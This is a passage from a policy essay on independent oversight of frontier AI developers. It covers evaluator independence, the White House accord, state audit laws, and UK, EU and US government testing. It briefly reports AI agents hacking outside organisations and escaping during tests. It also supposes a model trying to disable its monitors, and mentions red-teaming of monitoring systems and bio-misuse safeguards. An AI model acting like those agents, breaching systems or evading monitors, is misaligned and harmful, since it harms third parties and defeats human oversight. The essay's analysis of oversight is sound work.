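In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to OpenAI employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships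 over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

These pilots are limited and do not provide what Altman promised, but they let outsiders examine training and internal use, which testing a finished model before release cannot cover.

### Three dismissals

Five weeks before announcing the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

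The Associated Press reported both sides in October. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, even though communicating with METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

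NPR reports that they have also said they fear OpenAI is retreating from embedded evaluation. Korbak later said that Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to walk the promise back quietly.

It is unclear from the public record whether the three broke the rules. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and employees can sincerely believe a disclosure is part of their job when it is not. But an evaluator learns what to look for partly by talking to staff. If staff cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less, whatever the written access terms allow. Clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and an independent decision on alleged breaches, would help protect both sides.

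### Who counts as independent

Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. Among other things, AEF-1 requires that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman published a list of loopholes in the standard on 3 December.

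His simplest objection is that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left last month, recently worked as consultants or are negotiating a job. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and METR could still truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous employment. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask authors about their interests over the previous few years. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts interests from the past 48 months.

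Another gap is that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a shareholding by the developer's competitor but does not bar that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of being bought by a developer can tempt an evaluator as a job offer can, but on a much larger scale.

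Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' wish to be invited back. That wish can influence a report even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of another invitation after each mild report. It can expect nine more assessments on average. If harsh reports reduce the chance to 60%, it can expect only one and a half. For a nonprofit whose influence depends on access, losing seven or eight assessments could hurt more than losing a fee.

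*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a broader case against METR in September. METR takes no cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

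Much of this criticism relies on what the evaluators themselves disclosed. METR disclosed the social ties and the shared office, and Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures page for the job talks. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they cannot know by how much, and the reason for bias remains. An evaluator could go further and keep anyone negotiating a job with the developer off the team. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

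In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a weak survey of its staff. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access, and METR reported that the August risk report understated the acceleration. So METR criticized Anthropic even though further access depended on an invitation, and its first criticism did not end the relationship. However, this is only one evaluator at one developer, and that developer's chief executive had publicly named METR as a suitable choice. Nobody can tell whether METR would have been more critical if it had owed Anthropic nothing.

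### Secrets, skill, cost and time

Developers have reason to worry about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and run up charges on it. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

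METR ordinarily sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. OpenAI's pilots keep assessors in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which reduces what an intruder could steal from the evaluator, but the assessors still remember what they learned. METR now works inside two direct rivals, so it must keep each company's secrets from the other as well as from intruders.

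Outside evaluators have shown the skill to find weaknesses that developers evidently missed in systems they had built themselves. METR reported in October that one of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, one METR employee had done the same at Anthropic, also in three weeks.

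There are too few such people, though. METR had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, while Anthropic had thousands. Sending a team of six to each of five developers would take 30 of METR's employees. Money is probably not the main obstacle, because METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Training people or hiring them away from developers takes longer, and hiring from developers creates the conflicts that Bak-Coleman describes.

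The direct cost is small for a company the size of Anthropic. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which would come to roughly $265,000 even at $500,000 a year. The time the company's own staff spend on interviews and on deciding what to redact could cost it more.

Most of the delay in METR's main assessment came from gathering evidence after the events it described. Writing and redaction took less time, since METR published the assessment a week after the work ended. A team inside the company could notice a change as it happened, which is a good reason to keep one there permanently instead of inviting it in for each report.

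### What could these evaluators stop?

Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on what happens after a bad finding. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but it could not declare that they had crossed it or require any response. As Gyges objects, Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it has given METR.

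OpenAI's pilots bring outside evaluators a little closer to the people who make release decisions. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a release, and it will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. An alarming result could therefore reach people outside management who have the authority to act on it, though they are still part of OpenAI's governing structure and have no duty to follow Transluce's advice.

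Publicity can also have an effect. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic led some people to call for new laws on self-improving AI. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later the same month. Outside scrutiny may have influenced that decision, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Even a pause in releases would leave much of the danger METR described, which comes from a company's internal use of its models. Suppose that, while studying OpenAI's largest training run, METR finds a model trying to disable its monitors. METR can warn OpenAI at once and publish an account later, subject to redactions, but the training will continue unless OpenAI stops it.

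## The White House accord: auditors hired by the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access on terms negotiated with each one. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) In it, they made a general promise to President Donald Trump that each company would hire an outside auditor or evaluator.

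### What the companies promised

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits". Accountants use "controls" in the same sense, to mean a company's own safeguards and checks.

The first layer is a set of safeguards that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The safeguards should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the last item follows break-ins and testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. An internal team checks that the safeguards work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent outsider also assesses whether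 the safeguards work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
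|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team answers to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
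| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee could review the company's compliance without an audit report. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks. An auditor who started on 31 December and took as long would finish in mid-March, more than six weeks after the committee was supposed to meet.

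### Which jobs stay with the company

Under the accord, the company's own staff still measure what its models can do. The auditor measures the state of the company's safeguards and does not have to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The company also writes the trigger rule, if there is one. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", which are due in January. The phrase is the White House's, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, so a common standard may emerge, but the companies would write it.

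The auditor does some of the judging, but by the company's standards, because it assesses whether safeguards are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer designs a monitoring system to catch half of an AI agent's attempts to enter forbidden systems, and it catches 55% in staged trials. An auditor could truthfully say that the system is operating as intended, even though it missed 45% of the attempts.

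The company alone operates the mechanism that depends on the audit. If the auditor finds that the monitoring is broken, the internal team and the board committee are supposed to have it repaired, but the company can keep training and releasing models in the meantime. The accord has no penalties and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. None of its four layers requires the company to publish the audit or send it to the government, so nobody outside might ever learn of a bad finding. The board committee comes closest to independent control, but like a company's audit committee, it acts for the shareholders.

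### The case for a voluntary start

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He also argued that models are so complex that outsiders find it hard to get into them. He has a point, since few people outside the developers can test frontier models well, but that is a better reason to train more outside testers than to leave the decisions with the companies.

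Trump expects the authorities to catch anyone who misuses AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission normally pursues companies that mislead consumers, so it would be an obvious agency to act if a signatory falsely claimed to have kept its promises.

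On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Legislation might also become outdated quickly. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. Companies that meet regularly can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law.

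Speed is the best argument for the accord. Its deadline for hiring auditors came 93 days after the signing, while Illinois's audit requirement begins nearly 18 months after the governor signed it into law.

It is less clear whether anything will follow the voluntary start. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it more as an achievement, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The accord could still help lawmakers learn what auditors need to see and what they tend to find, but lawmakers would learn very little if companies kept the audits to themselves.

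### Choosing one's own examiner

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers might still read a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

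Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring her firm business. The gaps she describes are still in the text. Her interest matters more when judging her remedies. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on audit quality. These would all be useful, but none would stop a developer from choosing and paying its auditor, which is how firms like hers work.

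A developer's choice of auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors differ over what share of staged break-ins a monitoring system can miss before they call it defective. Their limits follow a bell curve around 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer that knows their habits and hires the most lenient will face a limit of about 13.5% on average. Disclosing conflicts of interest would not reveal this distortion, because no auditor has taken a bribe or changed an opinion.

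An auditor paid by the developer also fears losing a client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Arthur Andersen's consulting fees from Enron as a warning against such dependence. It also describes philanthropy, which has funded much of the outside testing of AI so far, as unpredictable and insufficient.

Philanthropy has not kept evaluators and developers apart either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network of evaluators in which the same names recur. The head of Guidelight, one of these evaluators, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. These links make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the developer or to its other evaluators, though they do not prove that anyone's findings are biased. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1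 standard at least requires evaluators to disclose some conflicts, but the accord does not mention any standard.

Accountants are preparing to enter the market. Desai reports that their American professional body, the AICPA, has joined with the company AIUC to offer an examination that combines SOC 2, an established review of how a company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This may suit a business that wants to buy an AI agent, but it is less clear that it would reveal whether an unreleased frontier model was evading its monitors.

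### A clearinghouse between developer and auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing both who chooses the auditor and how the auditor is paid. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and audit firms. The clearinghouse would accredit firms that showed they met minimum standards, and it would choose which firm did each audit. Developers that joined would pay fees to help fund the accredited auditors. The government would also oversee the audit firms directly.

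In the five-auditor example, a random draw would bring the average limit back to 10%. A single draw could still pick the most lenient auditor, but the developer could not arrange it. The clearinghouse could also avoid firms with ties to the developer, which a pure lottery would not do.

Pooled fees would also weaken a developer's threat to stop paying. If six developers paid equal amounts and one left, the pool would lose only a sixth of its money.

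Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a package of reforms that included random assignment and pooled fees, but many factories there skipped compulsory audits. The federation's fee scheme is voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Six companies have already promised to hire auditors and might be embarrassed to refuse a neutral one, but embarrassment is a weak basis for a system that is meant to work even when a finding would cost a company a lot of money.

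The federation prefers private auditors under public supervision partly because it expects federal agencies to become more partisan. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself need government oversight, and a government overseer can replace the leaders of the body it oversees, as the SEC did with most of the PCAOB's board.

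### Someone to audit the auditors

An auditor whom a clearinghouse assigns fairly may still do poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for credible oversight of auditors, so that audits don't turn into a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. An overseer could review a sample of finished audits, as the PCAOB does, and check whether the developer had denied the auditor access to anything important.

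This body could use the paper's four assurance levels until detailed standards exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If every audit under the accord had to state its level, and an overseer could challenge the claim, readers could tell how thorough each audit was. The paper also recommends going well beyond checking whether safeguards operate as intended, to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions.

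The same paper calls for many more auditors without any loss of quality. Six companies hiring at once, with a deadline at the end of December, will make that harder. Methods are also behind. AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation of their own that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. American brokers fund this private body and must obey it, and the SEC supervises it. It can fine brokers or expel them from the business, so the comparison holds only if the AI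 organisation could also punish its members.

### When an audit protects the company

Another proposal would license competing private firms, known as independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against safety standards set by the government. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, says that companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". This gives developers a reason to volunteer without letting them set the standards. But if developers can choose among the licensed firms, the firms have a reason to compete on leniency, and a lenient certificate that also helped a company in court would be worse than no certificate.

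The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people, miss the most important ways that AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. To avoid these failures, an assessment has to cover the risks that matter, including those the developer would rather leave out, and passing it should not excuse the developer from responsibility for harm.

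The center's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools for bias. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. Employers largely decided for themselves whether their software counted as a tool under the law. Of 391 employers that researchers checked, only 18 had posted an audit. The accord has a similar loophole, because each company can decide which of its safeguards the auditor will examine.

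### What the states require

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

| State | Outside audits | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required under its 2025 law, SB 53; newer laws deal with who can audit | $1 million per violation | SB 53 in force; newer laws signed in September 2026 |
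| New York | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted |
| Illinois | Every year, by an auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

California is building up the supply of auditors. Its September laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is still deciding how to apply SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects its choices to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York initially passed an audit provision similar to Illinois's, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

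Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors in Illinois must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This improves on the accord because a bad audit will be hard to hide completely and officials will receive it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made in good faith.

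The Illinois audit otherwise resembles the accord's. The developer still hires the auditor, and the audit checks the company against its own safety framework, as NYU Stern points out, so a company can make the audit easier by promising less. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026, so an auditor reviewing that year would have had to work out which promises applied in which month.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour. The public report may matter more, particularly to customers and insurers.

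State laws can still affect how developers operate nationwide. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for different states. But Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, and if it succeeds before January 2028, Illinois's audits may never begin.

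## Government testers in the EU, Britain and the United States: who can act on the result

A government can also test AI models itself instead of leaving developers to hire an auditor. Britain, the European Union and the United States each have a public body for this, but only the EU's can force a developer to act on what it finds.

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
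| Who tests | AI Security Institute | AI Office, part of the European Commission, or experts the Commission appoints | CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Agreements with developers | The AI Act | Agreements with developers |
| Access | What the developer agrees to | Up to everything the developer's employees can use | What the developer agrees to |
| Who can act on a bad result | The developer | The Commission | The developer |

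### Britain: testing by invitation

The British government founded the institute in November 2023. Developers have voluntarily agreed to let it test models before release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can release the model anyway.

In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers. It concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It also wanted to help write trigger rules, and had begun to work out which levels of ability should lead to action and which test results would show that a model had reached them, though developers are free to ignore those levels too.

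They have acted on some of its findings. In 2025 the institute tried to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some safeguards removed and let it read the monitoring system's reasoning. That September OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its monitors.

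OpenAI could make these repairs and still sell the product, so it and the institute wanted largely the same thing. Their interests would conflict if the institute found that a model shouldn't be released, and the institute could then only argue, publish or warn ministers. It doesn't need developers' money, but like METR it relies on them to invite it to test their next models.

### The EU: one body tests and acts

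The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. By default, the requirement applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

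The main provisions are *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which the Commission's website reproduces. The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

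Although Article 93 uses only the word "requests", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with them or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with half an hour's revenue for Illinois's largest fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

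The EU's access rules are stronger than anything METR or Transluce negotiated. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

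The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the danger is serious and urgent. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence, but it must be evidence of a breach of the Act. A developer with a model that dangerous has probably failed in its duty to reduce risk, though the Commission would still have to show how. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

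The Commission plans to use these formal powers only when technical talks with developers are not enough. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its explanation of what changed in August, calls such talks the "first tool of choice". Talks are quicker, and developers may be franker in them. But the Swiss supervisor also talked to Credit Suisse for years, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether talks are making progress.

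### Two kinds of outside expert

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation for it. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This would cover a consultant who left a developer a month earlier, whom the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist misses. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

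The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, either through an open call or directly from its Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 members, who serve for two years. The panel can also send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. This is a modest check on a body that both evaluates models and acts on the results, because the panel can draw attention to a model the office has overlooked but can't make the office act.

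Developers hire a different set of outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

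A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The first exception lets the developer make the initial comparison itself. The second could apply often while so few people can do these evaluations.

The developer also chooses its evaluator, so the meaning of "independent" matters a great deal. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for an expert workshop shows that the AI Office was still collecting views on that meaning in June 2026. By July the Commission had set a test of independence for its own experts, but there was still no settled test for the evaluators developers choose, almost a year after developers had to start following the Act.

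### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission had sent the companies requests for information, seeking more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

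By 6 December the European Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

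The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the public tester with the strongest powers of the three could recall a model from the market but do little about one that a company uses only internally, and METR found much of the danger in internal use.

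### The United States: a tester moves towards the White House

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that the 2025 changes made the centre the industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it the task of reaching voluntary agreements with developers.

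In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

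In July 2025 the centre's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time when combined with another technique. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

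ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees or a wish to please the industry could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

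The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure that America continued to lead in the technology.

The Associated Press did not report that anybody had changed a finding. But the centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The halt in publication may be more serious than the new reporting line. A tester that cannot block a release depends on publication for much of its influence, and without published reports outsiders cannot tell if someone softens the results.

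The centre's move closer to politicians would be justified if it brought the power to act on test results. The White House can put pressure on a company, but the testing agreements and the accord that the developers signed in September are voluntary, so no one has gained a clear legal right to stop a release.

The US centre is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. A Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to the administration in October asking for more money and expertise for the centre, along with independent testing by the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated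 Approach*.

### Hassabis's proposal: pass the test or stay off the market

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American body whose tests would eventually decide whether a model can go on sale. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. Most of its money would probably come from the industry, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

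The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

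The body would begin by designing its tests in consultation with the developers, who could then train their models to do well on them. Hassabis anticipates this weakness and wants the body to develop the skill to write its own tests, to keep them secret, and to revise them perhaps every quarter.

Thirty days at most is a short time for testing, because the British institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. That leaves little time to repeat a surprising result or argue about it. A test before release would also come after the developer had begun using the model internally.

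The final version of the scheme would give one body three of the four jobs described at the start: writing the standard, running the test and judging the result. The law would then bar any model that failed. This is an advantage over the British and American arrangements, because no developer could carry on after a bad finding. But developers would need to influence only one organisation, and they would provide most of its funding. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would at least stop a company from withholding its share.

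Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026 and said that the heads of other leading laboratories broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* casts doubt on whether foreign developers would submit to American approval, and identifies access to the American market as the only incentive he offers them. That incentive is strong for a company that sells mainly in the United States but weak for one that publishes its weights for free from China.

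### What Congress split in 1974

People who want to separate AI testers from officials with a stake in AI's success can cite the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954, it had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license reactors and keep them safe. Its regulators relied on its reactor development division for safety research, but that division put more effort into building a new type of reactor than into that research.

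In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. In January 1972 the commission began public hearings on its cooling standards. Experts from its own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the standards, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from speaking up.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to get their evidence from the people promoting reactors.

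Congress therefore separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it left testing and control with the same agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects reactors, commissions research and can shut a plant down. This precedent is a good argument against putting an AI tester in a department that promotes the industry, but it doesn't support taking away the EU AI Office's power to recall a model.

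By that standard, CAISI had a problem before anyone proposed moving its staff, because the Commerce Department exists to promote American business. The move wouldn't solve it, since the White House also promotes American leadership in AI. The EU has this problem too. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it gave some of the office's units the job of encouraging European AI.

The nuclear regulator did not quickly become vigilant after the separation. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misread a fault and cut back the emergency cooling. An NRC inspector spent months trying to get the agency to take the danger seriously. He got a meeting with two commissioners only days before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators made a similar mistake and part of the core melted. A presidential inquiry found that the NRC, which had inherited much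 of its staff from its predecessor, still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

A body concerned only with safety can also be too cautious, because it is blamed for accidents but not credited for benefits such as electricity. The NRC approved no new power reactors for construction between 1979 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but Congress evidently thought caution contributed. In 2024 it required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

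### A tester with no powers

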